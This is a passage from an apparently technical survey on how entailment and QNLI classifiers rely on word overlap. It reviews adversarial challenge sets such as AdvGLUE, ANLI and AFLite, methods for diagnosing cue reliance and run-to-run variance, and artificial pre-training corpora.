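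The finished dataset has 108,463 pairs. The Quora part has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases, and the main Wikipedia part has 65,401, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. The remaining 30,397 are swapped Wikipedia pairs used only for training.

### Distracting sentences from SQuAD

Neither HANS nor PAWS contains questions to be answered. The closest counterpart for QNLI comes from an attack on SQuAD, the dataset QNLI was made from. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, extended a SQuAD paragraph with a final sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. Their main method, AddSent, has four steps.

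1. Change the meaning of the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
2. Take a fake answer from a fixed list that has one for each of 26 types of answer. Here it is "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 handwritten rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
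4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three more remove any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the right answer.

AddSent then tries the surviving versions on the system being tested and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a version at random, so it doesn't depend on any system. People also took the test and were scored on how closely the words of their answers matched the correct ones. Their scores fell from 92.6 to 89.2 with AddOneSent and to 79.5 with AddSent. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary human mistakes, which are more likely to count when only the worst of several attempts is kept.

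Overstability is a fault in which a system gives the same answer even though the meaning has changed. Image classifiers are known for the opposite fault, oversensitivity, in which noise too faint for a person to see changes the answer. Word matching is a form of overstability, so a test for it has to change the meaning while keeping many of the words.

The added sentences have cues of their own. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that a system trained on them can learn that the last sentence is unlikely to hold the answer, and that the fixed fake answers are never right. The position cue disappears in QNLI form because the classifier receives one sentence without its paragraph, but the fake answers could still reveal the label.

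### Attacks on existing items: AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used 14 attack methods to build AdvGLUE, a test set for five GLUE tasks. Most of the methods edit a validation item until a classifier gets it wrong, while trying to leave the correct label unchanged. For QNLI, the team drew on a sample of 1,000 validation pairs. AdvGLUE's QNLI test set has 968 pairs.

| Kind of item | How it is made | QNLI test pairs |
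|---|---|---|
| Word changes | typos or similar words in place of important words | 453 |
| Changed syntax | a paraphrase or a restructured sentence | 159 |
| Distraction | an irrelevant addition, such as a random web address | 219 |
| CheckList | templates that test negation and the order of events | 80 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Jia and Liang's added sentences | 57 |

Wang, Xu and colleagues ran automatic attacks against three classifiers: a BERT model, a RoBERTa model and a combination of several RoBERTa models. They kept an edited item only if the two classifiers it had not been made for also misclassified it. They then removed items with more than 15% of the words changed and, for changes of syntax, kept the versions that an automatic measure rated closest in meaning to the original. Finally, five crowdworkers labelled each remaining item, and at least four had to choose the original label.

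According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, around 90% of the raw attack outputs either change the meaning or mislead people. Their appendix supports a weaker claim. For the word-level attacks on QNLI, the filters removed 94.6% of the outputs, but most of these never reached a person. The appendix to *Adversarial GLUE* gives the share removed at each stage:

- 63.6% did not work on the other classifiers.
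- 18.6% changed too many words.
- 9.2% had too little agreement among the crowdworkers.
- 3.3% had an agreed label that differed from the original.

The filter rate does not measure how many outputs were invalid, because an attack that works on only one classifier may still be a valid item. The quality was still poor, though, as people saw only about 18% of the outputs and rejected 70% of those.

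Even after filtering, annotators agreed less on the QNLI items than on those for the other four tasks. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.11 to 0.44 for QNLI, while the other tasks ended between 0.51 and 0.67. The last three kinds of item in the table skipped this filtering because Wang, Xu and colleagues considered them valid by design or already checked.

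Two examples show how different the QNLI items are. The first pairs the question "What was the population of the Dutch Republic before this emigration?" with a sentence that breaks off just before the figure, so the correct label is non-entailment. Changing "huge" to "hu ge" in the sentence made the classifiers predict entailment. The question does not contain "huge", so the word overlap stayed the same. The second example, from adversarial SQuAD, pairs "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" with "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th,1991." This sentence contains five of the question's eight words but is about a different event.

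Only the 57 pairs from adversarial SQuAD were designed around shared words, and all of them are non-entailments. A large BERT model got six of them right (10.5%), and a large RoBERTa model got 20 (35.1%). Typos and web addresses mostly test for oversensitivity, so the score on the whole QNLI part is a poor measure of how models handle word overlap. That score is also easy to misread because 59.3% of the 968 pairs are non-entailments. Only two of the ten classifiers tested scored higher than they would have by always answering "non-entailment".

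Choosing items that BERT and RoBERTa get wrong may also be unfair to those models. *Adversarial GLUE* argues that the items are hard for other models too, because ELECTRA, which played no part in the selection, averaged 41.7 across the tasks, below RoBERTa's 50.2. On adversarial QNLI alone, however, ELECTRA scored 57.5% and RoBERTa 52.5%. T5 was slightly behind RoBERTa on ordinary QNLI (93.8% against 94.1%) but five points ahead on the adversarial version. These QNLI results are what we would expect if the selection put RoBERTa at a disadvantage, but they do not prove that it did.

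Newer attacks use a trained program to choose the edits. *RL-ATTACK* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a program that changes words in SNLI and MNLI pairs until a BERT classifier gives any wrong label. The trained program lowered the classifier's accuracy more than an untrained version did on all three test sets. As with the older attacks, a wrong answer counts as a mistake only if the original label still holds after the edit.

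### People writing against a model: ANLI

People writing new hypotheses have more freedom than programs editing existing ones. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowdworkers a premise and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a classifier would get wrong. Workers saw the classifier's probability for each label and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a hypothesis fooled the classifier, its writer explained why the classifier might have failed. Two other people then checked the label, and a third broke ties. These checkers could overrule the writer, and the researchers dropped pairs without enough agreement.

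In one example, the premise is that melee weapons, unlike ranged weapons, are for hand-to-hand combat. The hypothesis, "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat," contradicts the premise, but the classifier predicted entailment. One of the three checkers chose neutral.

The dataset, ANLI, has three rounds. The classifier in the first round was a large BERT model trained on SNLI and MNLI. The second round used a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the first round and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with one picked at random for each attempt. For the third, Nie and colleagues added the second round to the training data and took premises from news, fiction, speech and other sources as well as Wikipedia. The test sets contain only pairs that the classifier got wrong and that people verified.

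In the table below, the verified error rate is the share of each round's hypotheses that passed both tests. The other columns give the test-set accuracy of classifiers trained on SNLI, MNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. Guessing would give 33%.

| Round | Verified error rate (%) | BERT (%) | XLNet (%) | RoBERTa (%) | RoBERTa, hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3 | 57.4 | 67.6 | 73.8 | 49.7 |
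| 2 | 8.1 | 48.3 | 50.7 | 48.9 | 46.3 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 43.5 | 48.3 | 44.4 | 42.8 |

The falling error rate means that writers found it harder to fool the later classifiers. The classifiers used during writing do worst on their own rounds. The original BERT model scores 0% on the first round by construction, and the RoBERTa models used for the second and third score 19.3% and 20.4%. XLNet, which was not used in any round, beats RoBERTa on the second and third but does worse on the first.

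In those two rounds, a classifier that sees only the hypothesis does almost as well as one that sees both sentences. Nie and colleagues argue that this is because the pairs are so hard that reading the premise barely helps. To rule out poor training data, they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, and it still reached about 86% on MNLI. But the hypothesis-only classifier scores above 40%, so the hypotheses still contain cues. Nie and colleagues accept that contradictions, for example, may contain more negation.

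ANLI is a test of general difficulty and doesn't isolate word overlap or any other single cue. An expert sorted 500 development pairs from each round by the reasoning they required, and found that 58% needed outside knowledge or further facts and only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or debatable.

Some recent work uses a language model to write the examples. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) prompts a model with an SNLI premise and a target label and asks for a one-sentence hypothesis. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes 3,000 SNLI examples that a language model edited with the aim of changing the label, for instance from entailment to neutral. Such sets are cheap to build, but classifiers may learn patterns introduced by the writing procedure. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, found this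 in a search benchmark for mathematics problems and note that removing individual items cannot fix it.

### Filtering out the easy items: AFLite

AFLite (Lightweight Adversarial Filtering) filters an existing dataset by removing the items whose labels are too easy to predict. *WinoGrande* (2019) first proposed the method for a commonsense test about pronouns, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI, MNLI and QNLI.

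1. Fine-tune a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the data, then set that part aside. For SNLI it was 10%.
2. Use the model to turn every remaining pair into a vector.
3. Split the pairs at random, train a simple linear classifier on the vectors in one part and let it predict the labels in the other. Repeat this many times with new splits.
4. Give each pair i a predictability score p(i), which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
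5. Remove the pairs with the highest scores, up to a fixed number k, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
6. Go back to step 3 with the pairs that are left. Stop when fewer than k pairs reach the threshold or when the set has shrunk to its target size.

Suppose a pair was held out 40 times and the linear classifiers labelled it correctly 36 times. Its score is 0.9, so with a threshold of 0.75 it could be removed. An SNLI contradiction whose hypothesis begins "Nobody is" would be a likely candidate for removal, since that phrase reveals the label.

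The reasoning behind the algorithm is that a good set S should leave these simple classifiers with as little to exploit as possible. Le Bras and colleagues measure this by the classifiers' expected accuracy on held-out pairs, R(S). Trying every possible subset would take far too long, but when all the splits have the same size, R(S) is just the average of the scores:

R(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ p(i)

Here |S| is the number of pairs in the set. Removing the pairs with the highest scores lowers the average, but retraining the classifiers on the remaining pairs changes the scores, so the procedure has to be repeated. On SNLI, RoBERTa scored 62.6% after the full procedure and 72.1% after a single round of filtering with one model.

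Le Bras and colleagues also tested AFLite on artificial data with a known cue. The points lay in concentric circles, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but 75% of them had extra features that revealed their class. AFLite removed many of the points with these features, which made the task hard again for a linear classifier, though a more flexible one could still solve it.

On QNLI, AFLite filtering lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 93.7% to 77.7% and BERT's from 92.0% to 63.5%. Given only the Wikipedia sentence, RoBERTa reached 63.9%, against about 50% for guessing, so the sentences contain some cues to the label. After filtering, this partial-input baseline fell only to 59.4%. Most of what AFLite removed was therefore predictable from something other than the sentence alone. This may include pairs with telling word overlap, as well as pairs whose answer is simply obvious.

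AFLite does not distinguish pairs that are easy because of a spurious cue from pairs that are easy for a good reason, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that some genuinely easy pairs may be lost. It also keeps the original labels without having people check them. A wrongly labelled pair may well survive the filtering, because a classifier that gives the sensible answer is scored as wrong. After filtering, human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, though RoBERTa's fell much further, from 92.6% to 62.6%.

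### Are sets built against a model fair?

ANLI and AFLite both use a particular model to select hard items, so another model might have produced a different test. Phang, Chen and colleagues examined this with 18 pre-trained models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They ran AFLite on the training data of four tasks, including MNLI and SNLI, and used the same linear classifiers to remove easy items from the validation sets. They filtered with each of the 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on each filtered set.

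Filtering with stronger models produced harder test sets. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set, but none scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa. Guessing gets about a third right.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next, most of all on MNLI and SNLI. Some of this is expected, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few answers can move a model several places. But chance does not explain why classifiers built from the same pre-trained model as the filter fell most. They nearly always dropped several places and never rose. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had little or no room to fall.

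A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the filters became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models may rely on simple cues. A weak filter would then keep the pairs that go against those cues, which other weak models also get wrong. A strong filter would label those pairs correctly and remove them. If so, the choice of filter affects which cues a filtered set tests for, as well as how hard the set is.

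Filtering also tended to keep items with disputed labels. Five people had labelled each validation item in MNLI and SNLI, and the stronger the filter, the less they had agreed on the items that remained. Agreement was high on the items removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. The disputed items could be difficult, ambiguous or wrongly labelled, and the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

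There is less evidence on ANLI, because only two of the 18 models had been used to collect it. When trained only on SNLI and MNLI, most models scored near chance on the second and third rounds, and only the largest DeBERTa models did clearly better. RoBERTa-large, which people had written those rounds against, scored lowest, well below chance.

Phang and colleagues advise testing a wide range of models and not judging an adversarial set's difficulty by the model that helped to build it. They do not conclude that researchers should give up on such sets. The filtered items are harder for all but the weakest models, and disputed items can be useful if a classifier is scored on how well it predicts the spread of human answers instead of on a single correct label. Filtering with several models might make the rankings steadier, but it would take more computation and would still favour disputed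 items.

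## When does a fall in accuracy show reliance on a cue?

Suppose a classifier scores 84% on ordinary entailment pairs and 50% on a challenge set that tests for reliance on word overlap. The drop may come from that reliance, but it can also have other causes. The challenge set may contain a different mix of labels. Its sentences may be unfamiliar, or hard for reasons unrelated to word overlap. The lower score may also come from an unlucky training run.

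### A worked example

The table gives the number of correct answers from five hypothetical classifiers on 400 sentence pairs, with 100 pairs for each combination of word overlap (high or low) and correct label (entailment or non-entailment). The overlap rule labels a pair as entailment when overlap is high and as non-entailment when it is low. The last classifier labels half of the pairs in each column correctly, whatever their overlap, and applies the overlap rule to the rest.

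| Classifier | High overlap, entailment | High overlap, non-entailment | Low overlap, entailment | Low overlap, non-entailment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap rule | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Always "non-entailment" | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Always "entailment" | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| Coin toss | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50% |
| Half knowledge, half overlap rule | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 75% |

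The first four classifiers behave very differently but have the same overall score. On the high-overlap non-entailment pairs alone, the overlap rule scores 0%, while the classifier that always answers "non-entailment" scores 100% even though it ignores its input. A test set made only of these pairs could not distinguish the overlap rule from a classifier that always answers "entailment", or the half-knowledgeable classifier from a coin toss.

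Comparing two columns solves most of this problem. Among the non-entailment pairs, we take the rate at which a classifier wrongly answers "entailment" when overlap is high and subtract the rate when overlap is low. The difference is 100 points for the overlap rule, 50 for the half-knowledgeable classifier and about zero for the other three. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a comparison of this kind in *UNMASK* to screen for cues. They check whether a classifier gives the label associated with a cue more often when the cue is present but the correct label goes against it than when the cue is absent.

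Accuracy can also fall because the mix of labels changes. A classifier that gets 95% of entailments and 80% of non-entailments right scores 87.5% on a balanced test set, but 80% on a set of only non-entailments, even though its behaviour hasn't changed. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a dataset for detecting fake news, separates this effect from a real drop in the ability to tell the classes apart.

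### Scores far below chance

A score far below chance is more informative than one near it. Someone who labels 100 pairs by tossing a coin will get between 40 and 60 right about 19 times in 20. If a classifier gets only five right, that is too few to be chance, so either something in the pairs leads it to the wrong label or it gives nearly every pair the same label.

McCoy and colleagues used HANS to test BERT and three classifiers without language-model pre-training, all trained on MNLI. Each model was nearly always right on the entailment pairs, where matching words gives the correct label. On the non-entailment pairs, most scores were below 10%.

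A chance level of 50% makes these results look slightly better than they are. The classifiers choose among three labels, two of which (neutral and contradiction) count as non-entailment in HANS, so a classifier that picked labels at random would get about 67% of the non-entailment pairs right. McCoy and colleagues also checked whether merging these two labels had caused the low scores. Adding the two probabilities before choosing an answer made little difference, and training with only entailment and non-entailment as labels gave similar results.

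All pairs in HANS have high overlap, so accuracy on HANS alone cannot distinguish a model that uses the overlap rule from one that always answers "entailment". BERT does not always answer "entailment" on ordinary sentences, because that would score only about 33% on MNLI and BERT scores 84%. But it could still answer "entailment" whenever a sentence looks strange.

A low score is weaker evidence that a model relies on a cue when researchers used a model's own errors to filter the test set, as Phang and colleagues did, because this filtering lowers the score whatever caused the errors.

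### Irrelevant and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that the right test depends on the kind of cue. A classifier should ignore a director's name in a film review, because the name is irrelevant to whether the review is positive. But an entailment classifier needs the word "not" to recognize that the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow", although it shouldn't rely on that word alone.

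They define the difference with two probabilities. Let X be a feature, x its value in some text and y a label. Y(X = x) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to x and changed nothing else.

Probability of necessity: PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y, given that X = x and Y = y )

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P( Y(X = x) = y, given that X ≠ x and Y ≠ y )

The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a text without the feature or the label would gain the label if someone added the feature. Both depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. They call a feature more spurious the further its PS falls below 1. A spurious feature is irrelevant to the label if its PN is low, and necessary but not sufficient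 if its PN is high.

They place word overlap in the second group. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "actor" in the hypothesis with a random word, as in "The teacher paid the doctor", usually removes the entailment, so the probability of necessity (PN) is high. Many pairs have high overlap without entailment, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is low.

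However, the high PN depends on the choice of replacement words. A random word changes the meaning as well as the overlap. A synonym would lower the overlap but keep the label, so PN would be close to zero if only synonyms were used. On this view, shared words are a sign of shared meaning and are not themselves necessary for the label. But a classifier still has to compare the words of the two sentences to judge the pair, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to ignore matches altogether.

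Researchers can test for reliance on an irrelevant feature by changing it and checking that the classifier's answer stays the same. This test is unreliable for word overlap, because changing the overlap often changes the correct answer. Researchers can instead keep the overlap high and change the label, as HANS does, but that requires changing something else, such as the grammar. A wrong answer may then mean that the classifier relied on overlap or that it could not handle the new grammar.

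Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sets of high-overlap pairs: HANS, and MNLI validation pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. Their classifiers were fine-tuned versions of BERT-base and RoBERTa-large.

| Classifier | Test pairs | Entailment (%) | Non-entailment (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 99.2 | 12.9 | 86.3 |
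| BERT-base | MNLI, high overlap | 96.4 | 82.5 | 13.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | HANS | 99.9 | 56.2 | 43.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | MNLI, high overlap | 97.1 | 93.6 | 3.5 |

RoBERTa-large appears to have a serious problem with word overlap when tested on HANS, but only a minor one when tested on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues attribute the difference to constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail "The artists saw the authors". McCoy and colleagues made sure that the verbs in HANS also appeared in MNLI, but some of the sentence patterns may still be unfamiliar to the model.

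The two sets also differ in word overlap. In HANS, every word in the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Non-entailments with such complete overlap are rare in MNLI, so most MNLI non-entailments must have at least one new word in the hypothesis. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of unfamiliar grammar from that of complete overlap.

### Accuracy at each level of overlap

Results from Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, help to separate the two explanations. They fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on MNLI, tested them on SNLI, and grouped the pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

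| Overlap | BERT, entailment (%) | BERT, non-entailment (%) | RoBERTa, entailment (%) | RoBERTa, non-entailment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (every word) | 99.7 | 13.3 | 99.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.8 to below 1 | 92.9 | 83.0 | 95.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.6 to below 0.8 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 91.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.4 to below 0.6 | 74.2 | 91.9 | 85.8 | 90.2 |
| 0.2 to below 0.4 | 64.5 | 95.1 | 78.5 | 93.8 |
| Above 0 to below 0.2 | 55.5 | 96.7 | 68.6 | 96.0 |
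| 0 (no word) | 61.6 | 95.2 | 77.2 | 93.6 |

Accuracy on non-entailments falls sharply only when the overlap is complete. BERT scores 13.3% on these human-written pairs, almost the same as its 12.9% on HANS. Complete overlap may therefore explain more of the accuracy gap between HANS and MNLI than unfamiliar grammar does.

The sudden drop also suggests that BERT reacts less to the share of matching words than to whether the hypothesis contains any new word. Relying on a new word is often sensible. In one pair, the premise has two men in wheelchairs reaching for a basketball, and the hypothesis is false because it changes "men" to "women". Without a new word, the classifier has to compare how the sentences arrange the same words, as when the premise has a young lady hugging an old man and the hypothesis has a young man hugging him.

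SNLI's labels are a weak point in this evidence. By Gururangan and colleagues' figures, the dataset has about 22 entailments for each non-entailment among pairs with complete overlap. If annotators had wrongly marked 3% of the true entailments as non-entailments, these errors would make up about two thirds of the non-entailment group, and even a perfect classifier would score badly on it. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI has noisy examples, especially in such small groups. HANS has artificial sentences, but their grammar determines the labels, so there are few labelling errors. BERT does about equally badly on both sets, which makes it less likely that either labelling errors or artificial sentences explain the failure.

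When the sentences share few words, BERT seems to be biased the other way, toward non-entailment. At this end of the table, it gets 96.7% of non-entailments right but only 55.5% of entailments. Rajaee and colleagues call this the reverse word-overlap bias. HANS can't be used to test for this bias because the dataset contains no low-overlap pairs.

The evidence for the reverse bias is weaker than that for the failure at complete overlap, because 55.5% is not far below chance. Low-overlap entailments can also be hard even for a classifier without this bias. One pairs the premise "Several young people sit at a table playing poker" with a hypothesis about "youthful human beings" who gather around "a flat surface" to play a card game. A classifier that misses the paraphrase may default to non-entailment, the label of two thirds of MNLI's training pairs. Low-overlap non-entailments are often easy.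 In one, the premise describes a woman holding a bird in a tree and the hypothesis describes a woman beating eggs for breakfast.

An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports this caution. They trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high overlap, in equal numbers for each label, so overlap did not predict the label. The classifier still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the two groups require different knowledge. High-overlap entailments often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap entailments often depend on facts, such as that northern Canada is cold. A difference in accuracy between overlap groups can therefore arise without any overlap cue in the training data.

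### Removing the cue

*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (2026), a paper on detecting fake speech, makes a similar distinction. A change in the data lowers the performance of almost any model, but a shortcut causes a selective failure. Diagnosing a shortcut requires changing the cue while keeping the rest of the input the same.

Ravuru and Srivastava do this with text. After their first screening, they have one language model edit each example to remove the cue without changing the relation between the sentences, and a second language model check the result. They then compute how much the classifier's probability for the cue's label changes:

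Δp = p(label, edited pair) − p(label, original pair)

A classifier counts as using a cue if the average change in accuracy is clearly negative. Of ten cues in MNLI, BERT used nine and RoBERTa used six. RoBERTa did not use some of the cues for contradiction that BERT used, although both were fine-tuned on the same data.

When an example contains several cues, the language model normally removes them together, so the change in probability may not be due to any one of them. Removing word overlap also means adding new words, which may also affect the classifier's prediction.

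A different approach is to give the classifier some training on the challenge set. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, continue training on a small number of challenge examples and then retest on both the original and the challenge data. They distinguish three outcomes:

- Accuracy on the challenge set recovers and ordinary accuracy stays high, which points to a gap in the original training data.
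- Neither score changes much, which points to a weakness of the model.
- Ordinary accuracy falls, which suggests that the two datasets conflict, for instance because their labels are distributed differently.

One challenge set adds "and true is true" to MNLI hypotheses. This lowers the word overlap without changing the label, so a classifier that relies on overlap should reject more entailments. But the phrase is also strange, which could itself lower accuracy. After training on only 100 challenge examples, ESIM, a classifier without language-model pre-training, recovered more than 90% of the lost accuracy. The original training data evidently had a gap that a few examples could fill. But ESIM may have learned to ignore the phrase, so the result does not show that overlap caused the errors.

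Recovery can also be misleading. On a set of arithmetic problems, ESIM recovered completely after 100 examples but lost accuracy on ordinary pairs. It had probably not learned arithmetic, because three simple rules get over 80% of the set right. The method is also uninformative when nearly all challenge examples have the same label, because the classifier can recover by learning to always give that label. For example, one set of antonym examples contains only contradictions.

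### Differences between training runs

In their first study of HANS, McCoy and colleagues reported that BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". McCoy, Min and Linzen then fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), varying only the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

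| Test | Lowest run (%) | Mean (%) | Highest run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI validation set | 83.6 | about 84 | 84.8 |
| HANS non-entailment, lexical overlap | 5 | 28 | 55 |
| – of which subject-object swaps | 0 | 19 | 66 |
| HANS non-entailment, subsequence | 1 | 5 | 14 |
| HANS non-entailment, constituent | 3 | 13 | 24 |

The earlier 0% was at the bottom of a wide range, and another run might have scored above chance. The failure on subsequences is much more consistent across runs, since even the best of 100 got only 14% right. Runs that score about the same on MNLI can also work differently inside. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes one group that uses syntax and another that treats a sentence almost as an unordered set of words. It cites a finding that the two groups lie in separate regions of the space of possible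 weights, with weights that perform worse between them.

Scores on many challenge sets vary more between runs than scores on standard test sets do. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) measured how much. Zhou and colleagues trained each model ten times and divided the standard deviation of its accuracy on each test set by that on MNLI. Because accuracy on a larger set should vary less, they multiplied this ratio by the square root of the test set's size relative to MNLI's. For BERT-base, the standard deviation was 1.51 points on HANS and 0.24 on MNLI. HANS is about three times as large, so the adjusted ratio is 1.51/0.24 × √3.06, or about 11. The adjusted ratio ranged from about 7 to 18 for the pre-trained models on HANS and reached 27 for RoBERTa-large on the arithmetic problems. The paper's introduction gives the 27 as a ratio of variances,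 but the results table reports standard deviations, so the corresponding ratio of variances would be about 750.

The cause is mainly that similar test items rise and fall together. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the classifier gets item i right and 0 if it does not, and let N be the number of items. The variance of accuracy between runs is then

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

where the second sum covers each pair of different items once. The first term is the variation that would remain if all items were independent. For BERT on HANS, its square root is only 0.10 points, compared with 1.51 for the covariance term. Because HANS has only 30 templates, a run that gets one template entirely right and a run that gets it entirely wrong will differ by 3.3 points on that account alone. The number of templates is therefore a better guide to the precision of a HANS score than the number of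 pairs.

Choosing a version of a classifier by its MNLI score does not help much, because MNLI and HANS scores are only weakly related during training. Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing the version with the highest accuracy on 80% of HANS and testing it on the rest. Mean accuracy rose from 61.6% to 64.3%, but the standard deviation barely changed, from 1.57 to 1.51.

Pre-training also adds variation. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pre-trained BERT 25 times on the same text, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. They then fine-tuned each model on MNLI five times. Accuracy on HANS non-entailments varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training run. Two classifiers gave the same answer to 88.3% of these pairs if they came from the same pre-trained model, and to 81.9% if they came from different ones. The difference was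 much smaller on ordinary QNLI, where the rates were 95.0% and 93.2%.

If researchers pre-train one model on each of two corpora and compare them on a challenge set, the difference may therefore be partly or wholly due to chance. More fine-tuning runs cannot solve this, because they all start from the same two models. For experiments with several pre-trained models, Sellam and colleagues offer a statistical test called the Multi-Bootstrap. It repeatedly draws random samples of the pre-training runs and the test items, both with replacement, and recomputes the average score. The spread of these averages shows how much a result depends on the particular runs and items. Such experiments need a lot of computing, as each of the 25 pre-training runs took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips.

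### Controls for a sound test

- Include pairs with and without the cue for each label, and report accuracy for each group separately.
- Give the scores that guessing, a constant answer and the cue alone would achieve.
- Use familiar language, or include pairs in the same style for which the cue gives the right label.
- Have people check the labels, and report their accuracy for each label.
- Where possible, change the cue without changing the correct label, and measure how often the answer changes.
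- Repeat the fine-tuning, and repeat the pre-training as well when comparing pre-training data.
- Use many sentence patterns, and take similar items into account when estimating the uncertainty of a score.

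## Does pre-training data change how far QNLI models rely on word overlap?

Researchers can test whether pre-training data matters by pre-training the same model on different corpora, fine-tuning each version on QNLI in the same way and comparing the results on a challenge set. Chiang and Lee (2021), in *On the Transferability of Pre-trained Language Models*, did this with two human languages, English and Kannada, and with several artificial corpora made of number sequences generated by a rule. They mainly wanted to know why pre-training helps at all. The artificial corpora have no meaning, so any benefit from them must come from something else.

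QNLI-Adv was built to check whether models with good scores had merely learned spurious cues. The model pre-trained on English did much better on it than most of the others, but the test's design makes it hard to say why.

### One design, many corpora

All the models use a version of RoBERTa scaled down to 8 layers and 41 million parameters. In pre-training, they learn to fill in hidden tokens. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in the artificial corpora, a number. The English corpus has 118 million tokens, the Kannada corpus 77.5 million and each artificial corpus 100 million.

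Chiang and Lee pre-trained one model on each corpus, then fine-tuned each model on six GLUE tasks, three times per task with different random seeds. For QNLI, fine-tuning took 33,112 steps of 32 pairs, or about ten passes through the training data. For comparison, they trained a model of the same design on each task with no pre-training.

| Artificial corpus | How a sequence is made |
|---|---|
| Uniform | random numbers, all equally likely |
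| Single words | random numbers with the frequencies of English tokens |
| Word pairs | random numbers that follow one another as often as English tokens do |
| Flat-L | every number occurs twice, with the two copies at most L places apart |
| Nested parentheses | every number occurs twice, and the pairs fit inside one another like brackets |
| Shuffle-N | blocks of N consecutive numbers, each block in random order |

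Some details of the corpora are uncertain. The paper lists Wikipedia as the source of the English text, but Chiang and Lee's code page, *Transformer Structure*, lists OSCAR, a collection of web text. This matters because QNLI's sentences come from Wikipedia. The code page also lists only 230,000 lines for the nested training file. If each line is one sequence of at most 128 tokens, the models' limit, the file has under 30 million tokens instead of 100 million.

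### How a program generates the sequences

To make the nested corpus, a program repeats one random choice and keeps a stack of numbers that it has written only once.

1. With probability 0.4, it draws a new number, writes it down and puts it on top of the stack.
2. Otherwise, it takes the top number off the stack and writes it a second time.

Suppose it draws 52, then 7, closes the 7, draws 310, closes the 310 and finally closes the 52. The sequence is

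52 7 7 310 310 52

which has the same structure as the brackets ( ). If the last number is hidden, the model can work it out by finding the one number that has no partner yet. Chiang and Lee call this an explicit dependency, because one token determines another.

Most of the pairs are close together. After writing a new number, the program has a 0.6 chance of repeating it immediately, and the average distance between the two copies is 1/(0.6 − 0.4) = 5 places. Pre-training on this corpus therefore mostly trains a model to find a nearby copy of the same token.

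For Shuffle-4, the program picks a random starting point, such as 812, takes the four numbers from 812 to 815 and shuffles them. It then does the same from a new starting point:

814 812 815 813 | 20079 20080 20077 20078

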